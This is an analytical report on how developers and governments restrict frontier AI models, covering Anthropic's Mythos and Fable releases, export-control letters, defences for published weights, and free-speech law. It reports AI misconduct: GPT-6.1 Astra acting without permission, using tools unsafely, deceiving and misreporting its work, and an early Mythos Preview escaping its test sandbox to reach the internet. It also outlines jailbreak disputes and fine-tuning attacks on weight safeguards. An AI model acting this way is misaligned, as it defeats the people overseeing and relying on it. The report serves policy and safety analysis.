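| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Anthropic expected that nearly 3,900 of the flaws it had already found would prove real and serious. Programmers had made 75 repairs. Even if they had made them all in the six weeks or so since the launch, fixing 3,900 flaws at that pace would take more than six years. Anthropic expected repairs to speed up, because software companies usually allow 90 days between reporting a flaw and publishing it, and that period had barely begun. But some maintainers had asked for reports to come more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

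The pace did not improve much. Nearly five months after the launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings of all severities, of which Anthropic's public ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but his figures come from Anthropic's records. They seem to cover only Anthropic's scans of open-source code, and so to leave out repairs like Mozilla's.

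An ordinary public model may have done as much good in some places. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for businesses, customers used Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. So a longer delay would have done little for open-source software without more people to repair it. Anthropic seems to have concluded something similar, since in August it offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source projects.

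#### The end of the delay

Anthropic said on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

The two statements can be reconciled. Anthropic had wanted safeguards that would stop attackers without obstructing defenders. Precision was the harder part, and Fable 5 avoided it by blocking most hacking-related work, including some legitimate work, and passing blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Early data showed that at least 95 per cent of sessions never triggered this. Defenders who needed the blocked abilities still had to apply for access, and from October they could do so at three levels. The arrangement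 has lasted, apart from an interruption in June, when an American export directive suspended access to both models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* records that access to Fable 5 was restored.

The public therefore waited nine weeks to use the model, but the restriction on its hacking abilities went on much longer. Rivals were already close. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's company-network attack in three of ten attempts, compared with six of ten for Mythos Preview, though ten attempts each are too few to be sure which is better. According to TechInformed, four publicly available closed models had completed the same attack by July, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts.

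Those models had safeguards, and their developers could ban users. The best open-weight model tested that month, Kimi K3, succeeded once in ten attempts. The head start over careful rivals lasted a few weeks or months. It was longer over models that could be downloaded by criminals, the people Anthropic said it was worried about.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its main concern was the model's own behaviour, rather than what customers might do with it. Earlier that month OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking under the company's rules, and had handled that danger by limiting who could use the most powerful features.

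OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in a statement that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it was more deceptive than its predecessor.

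Jain described a trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle gets more work done, but some obstacles, such as a missing permission, are there for a reason. If training rewards finishing the task and doesn't penalise getting around a missing permission, it will tend to produce a model that persists through difficult work but also bypasses restrictions.

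Vetted access would have been a poor remedy, because a model that falsely reports finishing its work harms honest users. A hospital with an approved account would get the same false reports as anyone else. Filters for malicious requests wouldn't help either, since the requests are innocent. The developer has to retrain the model or have someone watch it closely enough to catch what it doesn't report.

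Anthropic had handled a milder version of this problem differently. An early version of Mythos Preview escaped from a secured test environment, reached the internet and posted details of how it got out. Anthropic judged the final version much better behaved and let partners use it, but warned them not to leave it unsupervised where mistakes would be hard to undo. Close supervision may be realistic for 50 expert organisations, but it isn't for the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT.

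Jain's statement gave no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of OpenAI's standard. GPT-6 Astra, already on sale, might not clearly meet that standard either. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But Mint reports that AISI found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulations, to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on.

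The decision also applied only to the product. OpenAI planned to use the model's base for more reinforcement learning and for new models in the GPT-6 series, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). It wanted to investigate the causes first, which is sensible because a fault in the base could reappear in every model built on it.

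### Making a model safer to publish

In all three cases the developer left the model unchanged and adjusted who could use it. A developer can also change what the weights contain so that publishing them reveals less.

#### Filtering the training data

Before pre-training, developers can filter the training data to exclude documents about, say, making pathogens more dangerous. An outsider then gains little by removing the model's refusals, and would have to find the data to teach the model the subject.

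Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data has significantly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, and that one method used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as the training that followed. Filtering works best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering. Filtering out rude or toxic text does much less, because a little fine-tuning brings such behaviour back. Filtering narrow scientific topics has also had disappointing results. OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective, so the details of the method evidently matter, but developers seldom publish them.

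Mistakes are hard to avoid on this scale. Suppose a dataset has a billion documents, one in a thousand of them dangerous, and a filter removes 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and 5 per cent of the rest. It leaves 50,000 dangerous documents in place and removes about 50 million harmless ones, which make up 98 per cent of everything it removes. A stricter filter would miss fewer dangerous documents but would also discard more useful science.

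Filtering also fails when the attacker supplies the missing information. In one experiment, a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper. A model trained on such material may get more out of these documents than a filtered one, as an expert might compared with a beginner, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this on large models.

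Filtering suits some dangers much better than others. It works best in biology, which is useful because defenders there may need years. In computer security, defenders and attackers use the same knowledge to find flaws, so removing it would ruin the model for defenders. Filtering out facts about pathogens also does not stop anyone from giving the model a bad character.

#### Separable modules

Instead of discarding the dangerous knowledge, a developer could try to store it in a part of the model that comes off. AE Studio, a technology company that does AI safety research, and Anthropic worked on separable modules in 2026. In one general form of the idea, the developer divides the weights into a shared part, *S*, and a module, *M*. Ordinary training examples adjust *S*. Examples labelled as dangerous adjust only *M*:

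$$\text{on dangerous examples:}\qquad \Delta S = 0, \qquad \Delta M = -\eta\,\nabla_{M} L$$

Here *L* is the model's error and *η* is the size of the adjustment. After training, the developer can publish *S* alone and run *S* and *M* together for approved users. Filtering would need two training runs to produce both models. With separate modules for pathogens, chemical weapons, nuclear materials and hacking, for example, one run could in principle give 2⁴ = 16 versions. A vaccine laboratory could then have the pathogen module without the other three.

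Like filtering, the scheme depends on accurate labels. If a dangerous document is mislabeled, its contents go into *S*, which everybody gets. Knowledge may also be hard to separate by subject, since much of what makes a model good at designing attacks is ordinary programming skill, which has to stay in *S*. And an outsider with *S* and the right data could train a replacement for *M*, starting from a capable model that lacks one subject rather than from scratch.

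Developers could also publish most of a model and keep some of its layers on their own servers. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions, and that nobody knows how much harder this becomes as the model and the hidden portion grow. This arrangement is also slow, because the user's machine and the server must exchange messages for every word the model generates.

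#### Training that resists tampering

Developers can also try to make the published weights hard to retrain. In a common approach, they attack their own model during training. They fine-tune a copy on harmful examples, measure how dangerous it has become, and adjust the original so that the next attack will achieve less. If *θ* stands for the weights and *A*(*θ*) for the weights after a simulated attack, the aim is roughly

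$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{useful}}(\theta) + \lambda\, H(A(\theta))$$

where *L*<sub>useful</sub> is the model's error on legitimate tasks, *H* measures the harm the attacked copy could do, and *λ* sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance.

These defences have performed poorly so far. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But when other researchers attack them, even the best have lasted only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues, and many fail within a few dozen. One likely reason is that developers train against a narrow set of attacks and the attackers use different ones. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

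An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break even a defence that survived thousands of steps. Making the attack a hundred times longer would still not stop anyone with a few thousand dollars. The attacker's main difficulty may be getting good training data, which is the difficulty filtering creates. For now, filtering out whole fields looks like the most useful of these methods, but it helps only against dangers that come from specialised knowledge.

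### Tying openness to test results

Under several proposals, how open a model may be would depend on its test results. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers in which developers must demonstrate more safety to release a model more openly. Most models could stay open. If a model crosses a danger threshold but would be valuable to science, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict access to their records. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a closed environment from which they can't download the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

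Letting credentialed researchers download weights is risky because a leaked model becomes more harmful as people improve it, and LLaMA's weights leaked after a release of this kind. UK Biobank can cut off a researcher who breaks the rules, but a leaked medical record doesn't become more harmful in this way. The sandbox avoids this problem and seems better for truly dangerous models, even though it would slow some research.

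Özcan and colleagues want shared standards because companies currently set their own. They point out that in 2025 Anthropic kept Opus 4's weights closed and warned that the model might help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that did better on general benchmarks. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because a model can lead on general tests and still know less about pathogens. Nobody could check whether this was true of R1, because the two companies had not run the same tests.

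The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting American laboratories from antitrust law if they agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. A suitable model would have to be better than the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and not so advanced that it gave away the company's secrets, a range the institute concedes is narrow.

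If the safety limit stays fixed while Chinese open models improve, those models will eventually reach it, and no American model could then be both better than them and safe enough to publish. The companies would face pressure to raise the limit a little at a time, which an absolute limit is supposed to prevent. A release schedule adds to the pressure, because an evaluator who fails a model also makes its developer miss a deadline.

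All these schemes need tests of what a model could do after hostile retraining, and such tests are scarce. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported one before release. They also found no standard method. A defence can look strong against one kind of tampering and fail against another, and different researchers measure an attack's size in steps, tokens, computing power or effort. Until evaluators agree on a method, a developer could choose an attack that its model resists and so qualify the model for a more open tier than it should have.

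## Government limits on exporting and publishing models

A government can require every developer in its territory to withhold a model, so that the least cautious developer no longer decides for the rest. But officials have to act early, because they can stop a company from letting a file leave its servers but can do very little once strangers have downloaded it. The United States has gone furthest in restricting AI models by law, mostly with export controls designed for machines, materials and blueprints.

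### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If a model's weights are controlled, a company that lets a French engineer in San Francisco copy them has exported them to France under this rule, unless the engineer is a US permanent resident.

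Export controls generally don't cover published information. Under the regulation reproduced in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is "published" once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. This makes the law stricter with more cautious developers. Posting a model's weights openly takes them out of export control, but giving them to 50 approved laboratories on condition that they keep them private does not.

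| What the developer does | Does export control apply? |
|---|---|
| Stores closed weights on a server abroad | Yes, if the weights are a controlled item |
| Lets a foreign employee in the United States copy them | Yes, on the same condition |
| Posts them for anyone to download | Generally not |
| Answers a foreign customer's questions from an American server | Disputed |

The exclusion has exceptions. Some published encryption software is still subject to control, and so are files posted online that a 3D printer or milling machine can use directly to make a gun. The gun exception could be a model for AI because it covers files that a machine can act on but leaves people free to publish explanations of how guns work. BIS could try to write a similar exception for model weights, which a computer can run without anyone understanding them, but the regulation contained none in August 2026. A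 new exception would have to be in force before a developer published them.

### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

The United States adopted its first export rule for model weights a week before Joe Biden left office. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. BIS would normally refuse licences for most destinations. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied and partner countries could store weights in much of the world without a licence if they met security conditions. Foreign customers could still use hosted models.

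BIS worried that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights even once could keep the model's full abilities permanently and pass them on. Yet it exempted open weights, so a company might need a licence to keep one guarded copy abroad but not to publish the model to the whole world. BIS reasoned that no known open model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that their benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks for the time being. That was a reasonable judgment about the models of January 2025, but a poor basis for a lasting rule, because it let developers decide whether to publish, which is the one decision that can't be reversed.

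BIS also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one. If *C* is the computing power used to train a closed model, and *C*<sub>open</sub> is the amount needed to match the best published model, the developer needed a licence roughly when

$$C > \max(10^{26},\ C_{\text{open}})$$

The exemption makes sense because nobody has much reason to steal a model weaker than one they can download. But it also makes marginal risk a legal standard, with the weakness described earlier. Each stronger open release, from any country, would have exempted more closed models from control.

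Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, as BIS acknowledged. A common estimate is that training takes six operations for each token and each parameter in use. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, so its pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. A week after the rule took effect, DeepSeek published R1, which it had built on V3.

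The measure is even worse at identifying harmful alterations. Anyone could add at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations of training to a published model without the rule applying to it. By the same estimate, the insecure-code training described earlier would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations on DeepSeek-V3, roughly 30 million times fewer. A limit low enough to cover that training would also cover almost everyone who fine-tunes a model for ordinary work.

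Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), published two days earlier under President Trump, the Bureau of Industry and Security told enforcement officials to ignore the rule. Commerce objected that the rule would stifle innovation and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The department promised to formally repeal and replace it.

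The rule was still on the books a year later, although people often describe it as repealed. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office dated 12 May 2026, records that Commerce had said the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process of changing it was complete. The law firm Pillsbury warns companies that they still have some legal exposure, because the government has five years to bring a case. The rule was the American measure aimed most directly at the copying of weights. It applied at the right time, before publication, but only to models whose developers did not want to publish them. Nobody enforced it, so there is no evidence of whether it would have worked.

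### The letter of 12 June 2026

Commerce next tried to control the use of a model rather than its weights. Three days after Fable 5 went on general sale, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. This applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

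#### What the two sides said had happened

The dispute was about a jailbreak, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts of it. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had shown that it could bypass Fable's safeguards. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

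Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much more limited method, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The method turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. Its testers had found no universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, though the company expected that someone eventually would.

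Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". It argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop all new releases of leading models if the same standard applied to everyone. That argument is fairly strong, since no developer claims to have perfect safeguards, but it depends on the jailbreak having been narrow. Commerce gave no details of its concern in the letter, so outsiders had little evidence for checking either account.

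Even on Sacks's account, nationality was a strange basis for restricting access. A jailbreak that makes a cyber weapon is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. The order stopped American criminals only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign ones. It also locked out foreign engineers at Anthropic, and Rozenshtein points out that the company might have needed some of them to repair the fault.

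#### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter. These letters let BIS tell a single company, confidentially and without the usual public consultation, that it now needs a licence. Commerce had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

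The second ground only weakly supports the order. A model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws would plainly interest a foreign intelligence service, but a rule about particular countries does not obviously justify requiring a licence for every foreigner, including Canadians. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for this.

A more basic objection is that using a hosted model may not be an export. Tech Policy Press distinguishes access to a capability, which crosses the border, from the technology, which stays on American servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to let BIS regulate such use, which suggests that House members thought BIS lacked the power.

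Commerce could answer that customers can distil a model, using its replies to train another, so that access amounts to a slow release of the technology. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. For ordinary programs, the deemed-export rule covers only the source code that a programmer wrote, not the object code that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can often reconstruct something like the source code from the object code. If handing over object code isn't a deemed export despite that possibility, it's hard to see why answering questions should be. Distillation is also less of a reconstruction, since it produces a different model with different weights.

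Another theory would treat the model's answers as the controlled item. An answer that helps someone develop controlled hacking software might count as "technology", and the customer does receive it. Just Security considers the control of outputs a separate and largely neglected problem, because an adversary can benefit from a model's answers without having its weights. But this theory would support requiring a licence only for particular dangerous answers. To justify banning all answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute.

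#### How it ended

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the licence requirement began, Commerce told Anthropic in a letter that neither model needed a licence any longer. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter.

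Fable 5 came back on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The safeguards may have been a gain, but Commerce never published any part of the order in the Federal Register, where American agencies announce their rules, so the next developer has no standard to meet. The withdrawal also doesn't settle whether access to a model is an export.

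The order took effect within hours because the weights had never left Anthropic's control. During those 18 days, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that allows almost any use, and no government could have switched that model off afterwards. This is a reason to keep dangerous models closed, but it also gives foreign customers a reason to choose open ones. President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them. A government that shuts off models often, or without giving reasons, will push people towards models it can't shut off.

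### Whether publishing weights is speech

A law that stopped an American developer from publishing weights would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraints, orders that forbid publication in advance instead of punishing it later. The best-known case about a dangerous design is *United States v. Progressive* (1979).

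#### The hydrogen-bomb article

*The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Without access to classified documents, Morland had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits. He wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as restricted from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone outside the government.

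Judge Robert Warren stopped publication on 9 March 1979 and granted a longer injunction later that month. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb at home from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war, which no later court could correct. In the terms used earlier, he found a marginal risk and gave it extra weight because publication was irreversible.

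The injunction failed because on 16 September another Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No appeal court ruled on Warren's decision, so it is a weak precedent.

The restraint lasted 192 days, about as long as some estimates of closed models' lead over open ones. It ended because somebody else published the information, which is also the greatest threat to withholding an AI design. An injunction binds only the people it names and those who act with them, and anyone who looked hard enough could find the information. By suing, the government also revealed that Morland was on the right track. A regulator who publicly blocks a model because it is too good at designing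 pathogens would give rivals a similar hint.

#### Why weights are a different case

Publishing a model's weights poses a more direct danger than publishing Morland's article. A reader of the article would still have needed plutonium, factories and a large staff to build a hydrogen bomb, whereas someone who downloads the weights has the working product and needs only a computer that can run it. The claim that weights are speech is also weaker, because people don't read them to find out what their author thinks.

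The nearest precedents concern encryption, which the American government once licensed as a weapon. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that source code was protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and it struck down the licensing rules for publishing such code. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court ruled. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that the code's function may affect how far the government can regulate it.

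This reasoning doesn't transfer neatly to model weights, which are billions of numbers that no programmer writes or can read in the ordinary sense. But researchers do learn from weights, as Nadaf did from the activations they produce in a Qwen model, and publishing them is a normal part of scientific exchange. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme regardless.

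If courts follow the encryption cases, a paper that explains a training method will have more protection than the weights the method produced. That would suit a safety policy reasonably well, since publishing the weights is more dangerous than publishing the paper.

#### What a licensing scheme would need

The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. To ban a film, the censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect the film. The court must rule quickly, and the film can be held back only briefly until then. Placing the burden on the censor matters because many publishers give up when a censor can block them by doing nothing.

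Suppose a law required developers to submit a model's weights for testing 60 days before publishing them. Under the *Freedman* rules, a regulator that wanted more time would have to take its test results to a judge, and if it did nothing, the developer could publish on day 61. The law would delay a harmless model by two months and keep a dangerous one private while the judge considered the evidence. The judge would probably consider some of it in secret, because a full description of what the model can do might help an attacker. The judge would need evidence about what outsiders could do with the model after retraining it, and few developers have produced any.

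The June letter had none of these protections. Commerce published no criteria and set no deadline, and it left Anthropic or its customers to start any court case. Congress has also exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. The letter restricted a service, not a publication, so *Freedman* may not apply, although Legion LegalTech argued that Fable and its outputs are informational materials that deserve protection. But an export rule that covered open weights would restrict publication directly, and a confidential letter would be a very risky way to impose such a rule.

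### Testing before release

The United States has relied more on cooperation than on licences. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for AI companies to work with the government on releasing their most advanced models. According to Mayer Brown, another developer used this process later that month. It showed the government its new models and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared. The developer called this a "short-term step" while officials worked out a repeatable process.

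A voluntary process has no prior-restraint problem, because a company that disagrees can publish anyway. It also offers no protection from a developer who doesn't want to take part. But a company that has just watched a competitor lose two models overnight may not feel entirely free to refuse a request. In that case the company has no real choice, and there is still no rule that anyone can check.

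MacCarthy complained that these reviews apparently leave out open-weight models. If so, the government reviews only models that developers can still withdraw after release. Chinese developers also have no duty to take part. American testers can examine their models before publication only when the developer's timetable allows it, as it did with Kimi K3 but not with GLM-5.2, and even then they cannot stop the release.

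#### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to compulsory testing. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test such a model, including by attacking it, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to any company that offers the model in the EU, wherever it is based. Developers of open-source models are exempt from much of the Act's paperwork, but only below the threshold, so publishing a larger model's weights does not remove the safety duties.

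The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, but DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations would still fall below it. The European Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users. The Commission would have to classify the model before publication for the testing to be most useful, but officials may not know how capable a model is until its developer releases it.

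The duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Recalling a hosted model works much as it did with Fable 5, but recalling an open model cannot remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

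The EU therefore has a better tool than the United States for making developers think before they publish a model, but it can do little more than the United States after publication. The Act is also unlikely to cover someone who retrains a published model to be harmful. Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The retraining described earlier used less than a millionth. Ordinary criminal law still applies to what people do with a retrained model.

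### Chinese open models and distillation

In July 2026, American officials discussed measures that could have barred Americans from using Chinese open models. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how such a ban would treat a Chinese model running on an American company's own servers, one that an American start-up had improved, or a modified version hosted in Europe. These questions are hard because copies and modified versions of a published model spread quickly. The start-up investor Y Combinator and its co-signatories cite a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products.

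A ban of this kind takes effect after a model is published and, as Amodei argued, would not stop criminals. It could help with a different danger, that hospitals or power companies end up using a model in which somebody has hidden harmful behaviour. A government could address that danger by restricting unexamined models from any country in critical services, without restricting other users.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once weights are public, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The largest open models need expensive servers, so a government could still, for example, require the cloud companies that rent them out to check their customers. These checks would inconvenience someone who wanted to run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but they wouldn't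 affect anyone who owned suitable hardware or needed only a smaller model.

Distillation gives governments a chance to act earlier, because the distiller must use the original developer's service. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration was certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, partly to protect American investment in leading models. American suppliers need a licence to export controlled items to a listed company. But if answering a customer's questions is not an export, listing a company does not clearly stop an American developer from selling it access to a model. The listing would then mainly punish the company by cutting it off from other American goods.

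The Remote Access Security Act could close part of that gap. If it became law and BIS also made the models a controlled item, a listed company would need a licence to use them remotely. This would have a limited effect on campaigns like those against Claude, because people who lie about who they are will not apply for a licence. The law would give prosecutors a clearer offence and make resellers more careful, but the developer would still have to spot the traffic. This approach is close to the Atlantic Council's preference for regulating what people do over banning the code they use. It also avoids most of the free-speech problem, because it does not require stopping anyone from publishing.

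None of these American measures can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China. Only the Chinese government can do that reliably. Uren reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models, and by October it had proposed new export controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing wants the power to stop such exports but does not intend to use it for now. Such controls would apply before publication to models that American law can't reach, but the Chinese government would decide when to use them, and its reasons might have little to do with safety.

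## Whether withholding helps against rival states and their militaries

How much withholding hinders an attacker depends on what the attacker lacks. American officials write export controls mainly with China in mind, but China needs American models less than almost any other country does.

### What each kind of actor lacks

To do harm with a powerful model, someone needs its weights, enough chips to run it, the skill to adapt it, and data on anything it doesn't already know. Building an equivalent model takes much more of everything, especially chips. All four rows of the table are generalisations with exceptions.

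| Actor | Weights | Chips | Skill and data | Effect of withholding a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone criminal | Has only what others publish | A good computer or a rented server | Usually little of either | Large, if no similar model is public |
| Organised group | Has what others publish, or what it can steal | Enough to run and retrain a model | Can hire or buy some | Large, on the same condition |
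| State without frontier developers | Mostly depends on foreign models | Enough to adapt a model, seldom to build a leading one | Good engineers and its own secret data | Moderate, unless its spies are very good |
| State with frontier developers | Has its own, perhaps slightly weaker | Many, though perhaps fewer than its rival | Plenty of both | A delay, often of months |

Running a model takes vastly fewer chips than training one. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick, researchers at Georgetown University, describe a Chinese military laboratory that asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in May 2025. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a training run might achieve 40 per cent. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the largest Chinese training runs have taken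 roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. On 16 chips, one of those runs would take

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{25}}{16 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15}} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about a century. The insecure-code retraining described earlier would take the same chips about a minute and a half, if they had enough memory to hold the model. A group with 16 chips can therefore do a great deal with published weights and very little without them.

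Criminals already use such weights. The security company CrowdStrike found that hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). American developers could not have prevented this by keeping their own weights private.

States without frontier developers also build on published models. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model and partly funded by the government's AI programme, turned out to be built on DeepSeek-V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's Sea-Lion is built on Alibaba's Qwen. A hostile government with comparable engineers could adapt a published model for its army in the same way. Withholding would probably hinder that government more than it would hinder China, provided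 that Chinese developers withhold their models too.

### Military use of downloadable models

The best-documented military use of an American open-weight model is ChatBIT. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers, some at institutes of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. They built ChatBIT by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 to process intelligence and answer commanders' questions. Two researchers at a state aircraft company used Llama 2 to work on jamming strategies. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta had few ways to enforce it.

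ChatBIT may not have been very good. Its makers used only 100,000 records of military dialogue and didn't say whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau of Meta called the data "a drop in the ocean" and wondered what the makers had achieved. Meta had an interest in playing the model down, but she was right that the paper gave little evidence of a new military ability.

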